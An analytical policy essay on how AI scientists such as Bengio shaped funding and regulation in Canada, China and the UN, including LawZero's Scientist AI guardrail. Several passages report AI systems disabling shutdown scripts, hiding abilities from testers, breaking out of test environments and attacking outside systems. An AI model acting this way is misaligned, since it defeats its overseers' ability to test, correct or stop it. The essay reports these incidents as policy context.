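Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, after incubating it at Mila, his institute in Montreal. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that would estimate what is true without pursuing goals of its own. In Bengio's design, one part proposes explanations for data, and a second part weighs these explanations to answer questions, giving a probability when the evidence is inconclusive. Chatbot training, by contrast, rewards answers that people like, even if they are false.

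Such a system could act as a guardrail for an AI agent. If the agent proposed deleting a company's files, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the deletion would cause serious harm. The software would block the deletion if that probability exceeded a limit people had set. Because the guardrail has no goals of its own, it should have no incentive to help the agent deceive anyone.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI may need to be about as capable as the agent it checks, because it must recognise harm in plans that no one has tried before. Someone could also make a good enough predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Scientist AI could therefore remove the danger of a system with its own aims but leave the danger of people misusing it.

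### C$300 million

LawZero raised about US$30 million from donors at its launch and more than US$35 million by the time the Gates Foundation gave it a grant that August (The Logic, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). On 14 February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Five days later, Solomon said in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" and that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026).

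The two governments announced the amount on 16 September at the All In conference in Montreal: up to C$300 million in total, with up to C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* values the German share at more than C$160 million, so the C$300 million total is rounded. Journal du Canada's *Le Canada accélère sur l’intelligence artificielle avec de nouveaux investissements* (2026) describes both contributions as planned, which suggests that LawZero did not yet have the money.

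| Federal commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, 2024 | C$50 million |
| AI Safety Institute, 2026 expansion | C$50 million |
| LawZero, Canadian share | Up to C$150 million |
| Cohere, equity stake | Up to C$1.6 billion |

The Canadian government has promised more money to Bengio's laboratory than to its own safety institute, and more than ten times as much to Cohere as to LawZero.

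The ministers gave mostly economic reasons. In LawZero's announcement (2026), Solomon spoke of "sovereign AI capacity" and of AI built safely "on Canadian terms", and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned good jobs. Only the German minister, Karsten Wildberger, described the project as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". Each country will also get something for its money, since LawZero plans to build its computing infrastructure in Canada with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C, and to open an office in Berlin.

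LawZero linked the investment to recent incidents in which AI systems crossed safety boundaries. The best-known incidents became public in July, five months after the Canadian government signed its letter of intent, though the incidents may have made the announcement easier.

This is nonetheless some of the best evidence that Bengio has influenced a government. Few other people were asking for publicly funded nonprofit laboratories when he suggested them to the US Senate in December 2023. Less than three years later, two democracies agreed to fund his laboratory.

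### When the adviser receives the money

Bengio's advice now aligns with the financial interests of his laboratory, LawZero. He has no shares to sell because it is a nonprofit, but its funding gives him staff, computing power and a chance to test his own theory. At its launch, LawZero said its nonprofit status would insulate it from market and government pressures. That insulation will be harder to maintain when two governments supply most of its budget. An adviser who depends on a minister for money may also hesitate to criticise that minister for dropping a law.

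LawZero has an independent board and an advisory council that can stop Bengio from running it as a private project. Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, and members of the two bodies include the former prime ministers Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden. Their duty is to LawZero, so they cannot reassure taxpayers about how the governments chose it.

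The Conflict of Interest Act covers ministers, their staff and cabinet appointees, but generally not outside experts on advisory groups. If Ottawa pays the money as a grant or contribution, Treasury Board rules will require a written agreement, and the department will have to publish the recipient, amount and purpose. But LawZero's announcement lists no conditions or technical milestones, and none of the ministers it quotes mentions an open competition or an outside review of the science.

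In November Solomon defended keeping the terms of the Cohere investment secret, telling BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026) that they were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would weaken Canada's position in other negotiations. This argument would be much weaker for LawZero, which has no share price to bargain over and whose purpose is to earn public trust. The simplest safeguards would be to publish the agreement, have independent researchers judge whether Scientist AI works before each payment, and keep Bengio out of any federal discussion of how much to spend on research like his.

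The grant can be criticized as too large or too small. At the usual cost of developing a leading model, C$300 million might pay for a single attempt and leave little for 200 salaries. LawZero could reply that a guardrail need not match every ability of the models it checks, and that private companies have little reason to fund a system designed not to pursue goals. Those arguments are enough to justify the research, but Wildberger's description of Scientist AI as working "purely on the basis of facts" treats a hoped-for result as if it had already been achieved.

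At the same conference, Aidan Gomez of Cohere attacked the wider argument about danger, saying that some in the industry used talk of "extinction risk" to justify rules that would shut out competitors, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). His company competes with the larger laboratories such rules might favour. But Gomez also proposed that developers should have to prove their technology safe before deployment and report failures publicly, which is close to what Bengio had asked for. They would probably disagree about what counts as proof, because Gomez wanted precise, measurable risks and loss of control is among the hardest to measure.

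The head of Canada's largest model developer and the country's best-known campaigner for AI safety therefore both support a duty that the government has not proposed. Ministers granted Bengio's requests for research money because they could also count the spending as industrial policy, whereas a binding rule would have put them in conflict with companies and perhaps with the US government.

Carney has been bolder abroad. Two days before the LawZero announcement, he called for a world body, independent of the companies, to oversee AI. In the November budget, his government said Canada would explore creating one, possibly called the Technology Stability Board, to develop shared safety standards, assess advanced models and coordinate responses to new risks. Carney used to chair the Financial Stability Board, which does similar work on banks, so the design probably comes more from his own career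 than from Bengio. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members and relies on national regulators to apply its standards. Canada does not yet have a regulator that could do this for frontier AI.

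## Chinese scientists and their government

China, unlike Canada, already has an AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the internet. Several of the country's leading computer scientists share Bengio and Hinton's fear that people could lose control of AI, and since 2024 the CAC and the bodies it supervises have expressed the same concern in official documents, sometimes in very similar words. But Chinese officials take most of their scientific advice in private and rarely say where an idea came from, so outsiders mostly have to rely on dates and wording to trace a policy to a scientist.

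### How advice reaches the leadership

The most powerful audience a Chinese scientist can have is the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party. It holds a study session about every six weeks, at which an outside expert usually lectures and Xi Jinping, the party leader, gives a speech. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, party officials choose the lecturer, work on the lecture with them and hold as many as three rehearsals. One professor who spoke in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare. By the time the Politburo hears it, the lecture fits what Xi already wants to say. A scientist might change an official's mind while they prepare the lecture, but no record of that work is published.

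Two experts have lectured the Politburo on AI, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025. Both belong to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, one of two national academies whose members advise the state. Ministries also have their own expert committees. The science ministry's committee on AI governance, chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms in 2021 that required AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue has lectured at three Politburo study sessions on other subjects.

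Much of the detailed wording comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body that writes China's AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two institutions that worked on the latest edition, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, and mentions other research institutes and companies without naming them. Scientists who join this work have a role somewhat like Bengio's in Brussels, but outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for which chapter.

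State-backed laboratories also connect scientists with the government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models, has published a framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and employs researchers who explain government policy in public.

### The April 2025 study session

Zheng, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who works mainly on computer vision, lectured the Politburo on 25 April 2025. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he made suggestions, but not what they were.

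Xi spoke mostly about chips, software, data and using AI in industry. In one paragraph he said that AI also brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told DigiChina's *Forum* that no Chinese leader had previously called AI's risks unprecedented. They also pointed out that Xi named no particular technology or danger, so it is unclear whether he had loss of control in mind.

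ChinaTalk notes that both of the Politburo's AI lecturers had spoken about risk, and concludes that Xi's chosen experts are more like Bengio and Hinton than like LeCun. This fits Gao, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks. Zheng is a weaker fit because his warnings are much milder than Hinton's forecasts. He has called AI a double-edged sword and cautioned colleagues against both hype and complacency. Helen Toner, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at Georgetown University, told DigiChina that the choice of an "old-school" researcher suggested little special interest in recent developments such as language models.

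### The worried scientists and their opponents

Andrew Yao is the most prominent of the worried scientists. He won the Turing Award in 2000 for theoretical computer science and heads both the College of AI and the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences at Tsinghua. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) describes him as the leading member of a group of elite scientists whom the party listens to. Xi has sent him a personal letter of praise, which shows how highly Xi regards him, but Yao's two decades of training China's computer scientists are enough to explain the letter.

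Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In 2023 he compared AI with nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. Yi Zeng directs a centre on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has served on a United Nations advisory body. He has warned that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants, though he thinks the main obstacle to living with one is how humans treat other forms of life.

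*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects these remarks and an older one by Fang Binxing, the engineer best known for China's internet censorship system. Fang wrote in 2020 that AI systems willing to harm people to defend their own "right to survive" would bring disaster for humanity. He is close to the security establishment, so Chinese officials could have learned about loss of control from a Chinese expert three years before Hinton left Google.

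Other Chinese experts think the country has more urgent problems. Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, has argued that AI matters as much as the Mao-era project to produce nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The Economist counts him among the "accelerationists", who oppose burdensome rules. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, researchers at a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that AGI might escape human control, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. Their case is more careful than LeCun's dismissal, since a government with limited staff has to rank some risks below others. But it depends on a forecast made before AI agents began breaking out of test environments in 2026.

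### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023, Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell convened the first of four meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the series and describes the meetings on its website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

| Meeting | Main demands | Reported contact with officials |
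|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Developers to spend a third of their AI research budget on safety, and to satisfy regulators during training and before release that the most advanced models will not cross agreed red lines | None |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | A ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, deceive their makers, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Senior Chinese officials |
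| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research on checking their claims | A group of policymakers, joined by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, global red lines backed by an international body, and systems designed to be safe from the start | Senior Chinese officials |

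Hinton signed the Beijing and Venice statements and went to Shanghai. By then the scientists were basing their arguments on experiments, and they wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but they do not name the officials, and a host can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. Who took part is better evidence that the meetings mattered in China. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the statements, and she probably knows better than most computer scientists how to get a paper to the relevant officials. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution, co-hosted the fourth meeting, which it would hardly have done against the government's wishes.

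The dialogues may have influenced one company. Zhang Peng, head of the model developer Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement. Two months later, Zhipu became the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of the safety commitments at the Seoul summit (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Zhipu also had customers and investors to impress, so its signature is at most weak evidence of the dialogues' influence.

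### A borrowed phrase

The clearest sign that the dialogues may have influenced Xi's own language is that he called AI an "international public good" at the April 2025 session. Xue was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", meaning something that benefits every country whoever pays for it. Xue and the other scientists in Venice used the same phrase seven months before Xi's remark. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told DigiChina that Xi had borrowed the term directly from statements like the one in Venice.

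ChinaTalk finds it plausible that Xi took the phrase from Xue, but notes that he changed its meaning. The scientists meant that every country gains when one country makes AI safer. Xi used the phrase in a passage about helping poorer countries build up their technology, to mean that AI itself would benefit the world.

Xi's call for early warning has a similar history. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit and presented it as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The association's documents mentioned setting "early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten human existence, and Xi asked for early warning systems two months later. But Wagner and Zhou point to comparable language in the 2021 ethics norms and in a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. Xi could have taken the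 idea from ordinary disaster planning, which Xue had lectured the Politburo on in 2019.

The association is quite different from the British institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) presents it as the work of prominent experts who faced "substantial domestic challenges". In ChinaTalk's view, it was mostly a place to talk to foreigners in its first months. The association gave Chinese scientists a recognised seat at international meetings, which they had lacked, but no power to demand a company's model.

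### Loss of control in the official texts

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the first dialogue. They apply to services offered to the public and cover matters such as banned content, training data and users' rights, but they contain no clause on loss of control.

In standards published on 29 February 2024, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". The scientists signed a nearly identical list of red lines in Beijing, but they met ten days later, so their statement cannot have been the source. Some of them may have advised the committee privately. The same standards told providers to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that a later set of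 TC260 standards applies the label of safety to practices that serve the party's control of information. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so one document can serve both purposes.

In September 2024 TC260 issued the first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

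The new principle is the best evidence of a connection to the scientists. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained it in a commentary on the CAC's website and called the change a "major leap" in the thinking behind the framework. His laboratory had co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue less than two months earlier. The CAC evidently trusts the laboratory enough to let one of its researchers interpret policy, but this does not show that the laboratory wrote the principle. The dialogue, held in July, was probably too late to have prompted a change that TC260 published in mid-September.

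### Policy in 2026

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. She was unsure whether he meant the same thing by it as Bengio does. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control or to reliance on domestic technology.

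The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is much less ambiguous. The committee wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction might exceed their control. It described models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and, in one case, broke into real outside systems to get a better test score.

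The last example closely resembles the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face in July, and the attack explains the passage better than any scientist's advice. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got past the restrictions of a British test environment. These incidents made the scientists look right, but officials would have had to respond to the incidents even if they had ignored every dialogue.

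The framework is only guidance, and TC260 still calls promoting innovation the "first priority". Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express (*Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*) that the framework asks developers to check safety during training but gives no outside evaluator a legal right to watch. The scientists' red lines prohibited behaviours that the framework treats as risks to manage. Their proposal that companies spend a third of their research budget on safety has no known counterpart in Chinese policy.

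Officials have gone further on AI agents. In May the CAC and two other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and listed "operational loss of control" among the risks. A compulsory national standard on agent safety is also in preparation, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It could become the first binding Chinese text to directly address the scientists' main concern.

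### Who outranks the scientists

Several observers doubt that the scientists have much influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judges that many academic debates have had little effect on policy. After the July conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the authorities were still mainly concerned with politically sensitive content, and expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress. The wording of the framework released two months later is evidence against that forecast, but the framework is much weaker evidence of progress towards binding rules.

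Lee thinks the experts worried about frontier AI have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. When Chen Yixin, the state security minister, set out six kinds of AI risk in September, he began with hostile forces using fake videos to stir up unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and more domestic technology. The industrial ministries, meanwhile, aim for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2030. Loss of control is one of the few dangers the scientists can raise without opposing either group, because the party's desire for control gives it its own reasons to oppose AI it cannot switch off.

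Chinese scientists have had less success where their advice would slow development or give outsiders a say in it. When American company heads called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization since 2025, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The scientists in Shanghai had wanted an international body to verify that nobody crossed the red lines, but China has presented its organisation mainly as a way to share the technology.

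Xi and Trump agreed in Washington that September to start a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The channel resembles the emergency arrangements that the scientists requested in Venice. However, the American side proposed incident notification, so the idea is unlikely to have come from the Chinese scientists' advice to their own government.

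## The United Nations scientific panel

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. China supported the panel and the United States voted against it. The members elected Bengio as one of two co-chairs, so he now leads two international assessments of AI. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July and presented it to governments in Geneva five days later.

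### Two earlier boards

The UN had been taking advice from machine-learning researchers since August 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres appointed seven outside scientists to a Scientific Advisory Board that covers all of science. They included Bengio and Fei-Fei Li, who took opposite sides on California's SB 1047 a year later.

On 26 October 2023, the day Sunak, in London, proposed a global expert panel, Guterres launched a second group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its roughly 40 members included the machine-learning researchers Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, Petri Myllymäki of the University of Helsinki and Nazneen Rajani, then at Hugging Face. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, were also members. Most of the others came from government, law, business or the social sciences.

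In September 2024 the advisory body proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. Governments promised both that month in the Global Digital Compact and created them by a resolution in August 2025. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres credited the advisory body with recommending the panel. The body's advice clearly helped, but Sunak and others had already wanted something similar, and only a few of the body's members were machine-learning researchers.

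According to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, the hardest argument in the negotiations was about the panel's independence (*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel. They could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to write its own.

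The United States let the resolution pass without a vote but forced a vote the same morning on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### The February vote

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates before he sent a list to the General Assembly.

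By then the American position had hardened. The US representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate anything, so her objection was really to what other parts of the UN might do with its findings. The Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Two of the new members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American.

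Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, who works for Sberbank. It said he had close links to state institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank. In their July report, the panel's members listed Sberbank's GigaChat among the world's open models and named AI Journey, a Sberbank conference, alongside the Bletchley summit series as a place where developers and governments already talk. Both mentions are minor, and other members may have suggested them, but readers could not check because the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests.

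China asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to develop and govern AI) as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (the bloc of developing countries) and China, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping the rules. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure.

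### Who the members are

About half of the 40 members are machine-learning researchers, counting those who work on language processing, computer vision and data mining. The count is approximate because several others are computer scientists in neighbouring fields such as privacy and human-computer interaction. Besides Bengio, the machine-learning researchers include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, Balaraman Ravindran of India, Yutaka Matsuo of Japan and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal. Hinton, LeCun, Li and Yao are not members.

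The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Sonia Livingstone studies children's use of digital media, Leslie Teo is an economist and Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher. Members like these can assess evidence about harm to children, jobs or public debate, which few machine-learning researchers are trained to do.

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* mentions one at Google DeepMind and another at Microsoft. These company employees can explain how companies develop and test AI, but they also help assess their own employers' products.

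### A report in a month and a half

The panel first met in March. Ressa told reporters that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. They held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report's figures only go up to May.

Three editors from the United Nations University helped with the drafting and answered to the panel on content. Nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke recalls that governments had not wanted to give it that job.

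The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. That scrutiny is a good reason to take the surviving findings seriously, but readers cannot see which claims members dropped or who objected to those that remain.

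In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues point out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want it to publish competing views and say how strong the evidence is for each. Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was not hostile to the idea of having one. Britain had asked for much the same thing in February, but the panel had not done it when the report came out.

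### Pace, power and control

Ressa summarised the findings in three points: AI's progress was not slowing, power was becoming concentrated and control was "not guaranteed". She cited Humanity's Last Exam as evidence for the first. The best score on this test, which has 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

The members estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025.

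They wrote that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would obey instructions, and that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. They judged that existing oversight could not manage the growing risk of losing control of agents. Bengio's other team had concluded in February that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns people's safeguards and the second concerns the systems' abilities.

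Much of the report is about inequality. For example, machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The members cited a UN count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. They argued that these countries need both access to AI and the capacity to influence how it develops. China and the Group of 77 had asked for this emphasis, though researchers from Uganda or Burkina Faso would probably have raised the issue anyway.

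The members were more cautious about jobs. One study found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers. Danish data showed almost no effect. The members concluded that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, and that research does not yet allow a clear forecast.

Two of the eight chapters that set out the panel's main evidence deal chiefly with testing and controlling advanced systems. The other six cover market concentration, languages, national capacity, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation and human rights. Tucker and colleagues therefore overstate the text's emphasis when they complain that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems, and that these priorities match the research interests of its most prominent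 members. They have a stronger case when they ask how the panel chose and ranked its subjects, because the panel did not explain this.

The co-chairs' influence on the text is easier to see. The "evidence dilemma", the organising idea of Bengio's 2026 safety report, reappears, and one chapter warns that AI can erode "the shared reality", a phrase Ressa has used for years in speeches about disinformation.

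The panel left out military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and chemical or biological misuse, because the 2025 resolution restricts it to civilian matters. Governments can still get its view on whether a criminal might use a model to attack a power station.

### The refusal to recommend

At the launch, Guterres told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Bengio and Ressa then took questions. When a reporter from the Italian news agency ANSA asked what concrete commitment they would push for in Geneva, Ressa replied that the panel supplied facts and left policy to the member states.

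A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The US government had just lifted an order that had made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Bengio said the answer was the same as the one just given, and added that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence.

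A reporter from Agence France-Presse said that climate scientists had spent years describing the problem, that "it didn't work", and that many of them had then begun telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that facts and preferences were different, and that "the truth gets distorted" when people mix them. People who had watched governments argue over the climate panel's summaries had advised him to keep the two apart. Outside the panel, he and Ressa would still campaign for policies, as many of their colleagues did.

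Bengio's argument holds for choices between values, since a computer scientist has no special authority to decide how much economic growth a country should give up for safety. But an expert can say what testing would require without deciding whether a government should mandate it. Bengio himself had suggested in Delhi that scientists set out policy options and their likely consequences, and Ressa told another reporter that the panel offered "the evidence and the options".

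In practice the members made recommendations. They wrote that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and they called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers and governments. Ressa told reporters that the most urgent change was to regulate systems built to persuade and manipulate people, rather than individual pieces of content. When a reporter from Rappler, the news site Ressa co-founded, asked how to fill the gaps in the evidence, Bengio said he was being asked for a recommendation and then argued for more independent research.

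Advice given in passing like this is harder to evaluate than a formal proposal because nobody has to estimate its cost or compare it with alternatives. A UN panel that suggests a larger role for the UN should be especially careful to make that comparison.

Ressa also argued that avoiding prescriptions made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". That may be true for Beijing and Manila, but the US government had opposed the panel before it published anything.

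### Geneva

Ressa told the reporters that the prescribing would happen the following week, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That was optimistic, because the United Nations describes the dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. Ressa sounded less sure in an interview with UN News (2026), where she said that only the UN could deal with the technology and then asked, "will its Member States move?"

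More than 3,000 people came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel was scheduled to present its report for an hour on the first morning.

Tanner and colleagues report that the European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, wanted governments to start from trustworthy science that no interested party controlled, and warned them against a "race to the bottom". He was supporting the panel's purpose more than any particular finding. Although its representative had criticised the dialogue in February, the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to take part. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, themes that did not obviously come from the panel.

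In the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The scientists' warnings about control therefore reached an audience more interested in their findings on inequality.

The main product of the two-day dialogue was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They reported calls to go beyond access to AI and build countries' capacity to develop, shape and govern it. The wording is close to the panel's, but developing countries had been asking for this since at least 2025, so the panel probably gave them a scientific source for a demand they already had. No government is known to have made a commitment because of the panel's report. At the opening, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, which the panel had covered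 at length, but there is no sign that the idea came from the panel.

Specialists who discussed the meeting at a Brookings forum later that month were fairly positive. Several thought the panel had helped the UN talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building, and some saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. They also noted that the panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more of the dialogues the panel was created to inform, in New York in May 2027.

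### Who pays

The panel's future also depends on donors. It thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money comes from the technology business, but did not say how much each had given or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues recommend a shared fund, so that no country's money pays for a particular piece of work. They also recommend publishing members' interests and setting rules on when members must step aside. They do not allege that the donors have captured the panel.

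Their case became stronger in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties do not prove that anyone softened a finding, and the members had been quite hard on the companies, writing that safety assurance largely depends on developers' goodwill. But the panel should be able to publish its members' interests, since it asks companies for more openness.

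Bengio has another potential conflict of interest. Germany helps fund the panel he co-chairs, and that same September it promised up to €100 million to his laboratory, LawZero. The two decisions may be unrelated, but he should be the first to publish a full declaration of his interests.

### Two assessments, one scientist

The UN panel has a much wider remit than the International AI Safety Report, which now concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The panel must also assess AI's benefits, its older and narrower uses, and its effects on rights, culture and the environment. The panel's authority comes from a General Assembly vote, whereas the safety report grew out of the Bletchley summit, which most countries did not attend. Countries that were absent from Bletchley have more reason to trust the panel because they could vote on its members.

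Bengio works on both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, so he can keep the two teams from duplicating work. The safety report has already narrowed its scope, partly because the UN panel exists. Bengio has less control at the UN, where he shares the chair and has 39 colleagues to persuade, than over the safety report, for which he has final responsibility.

On frontier risk, though, the two reports overlap a great deal. The UN panel cites the 2026 safety report for the evidence dilemma, for the claim about developers' goodwill and for its criticism of existing governance, and lists it twice in the references under separate numbers. Participants at the Brookings forum thought that views of AI risk were converging, partly because of these two reports. Some of that convergence is one scientist's synthesis appearing in both reports, so a government that reads both should not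 count it as two independent confirmations.

The panel plans shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether governance measures work. These would add much more to the safety report than another general survey of AI's capabilities. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Governments would get a second opinion if its chapter on frontier AI reviewed the original studies and had a lead author who took no part in Bengio's other report.

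## Whether these researchers are the right people to advise on risk

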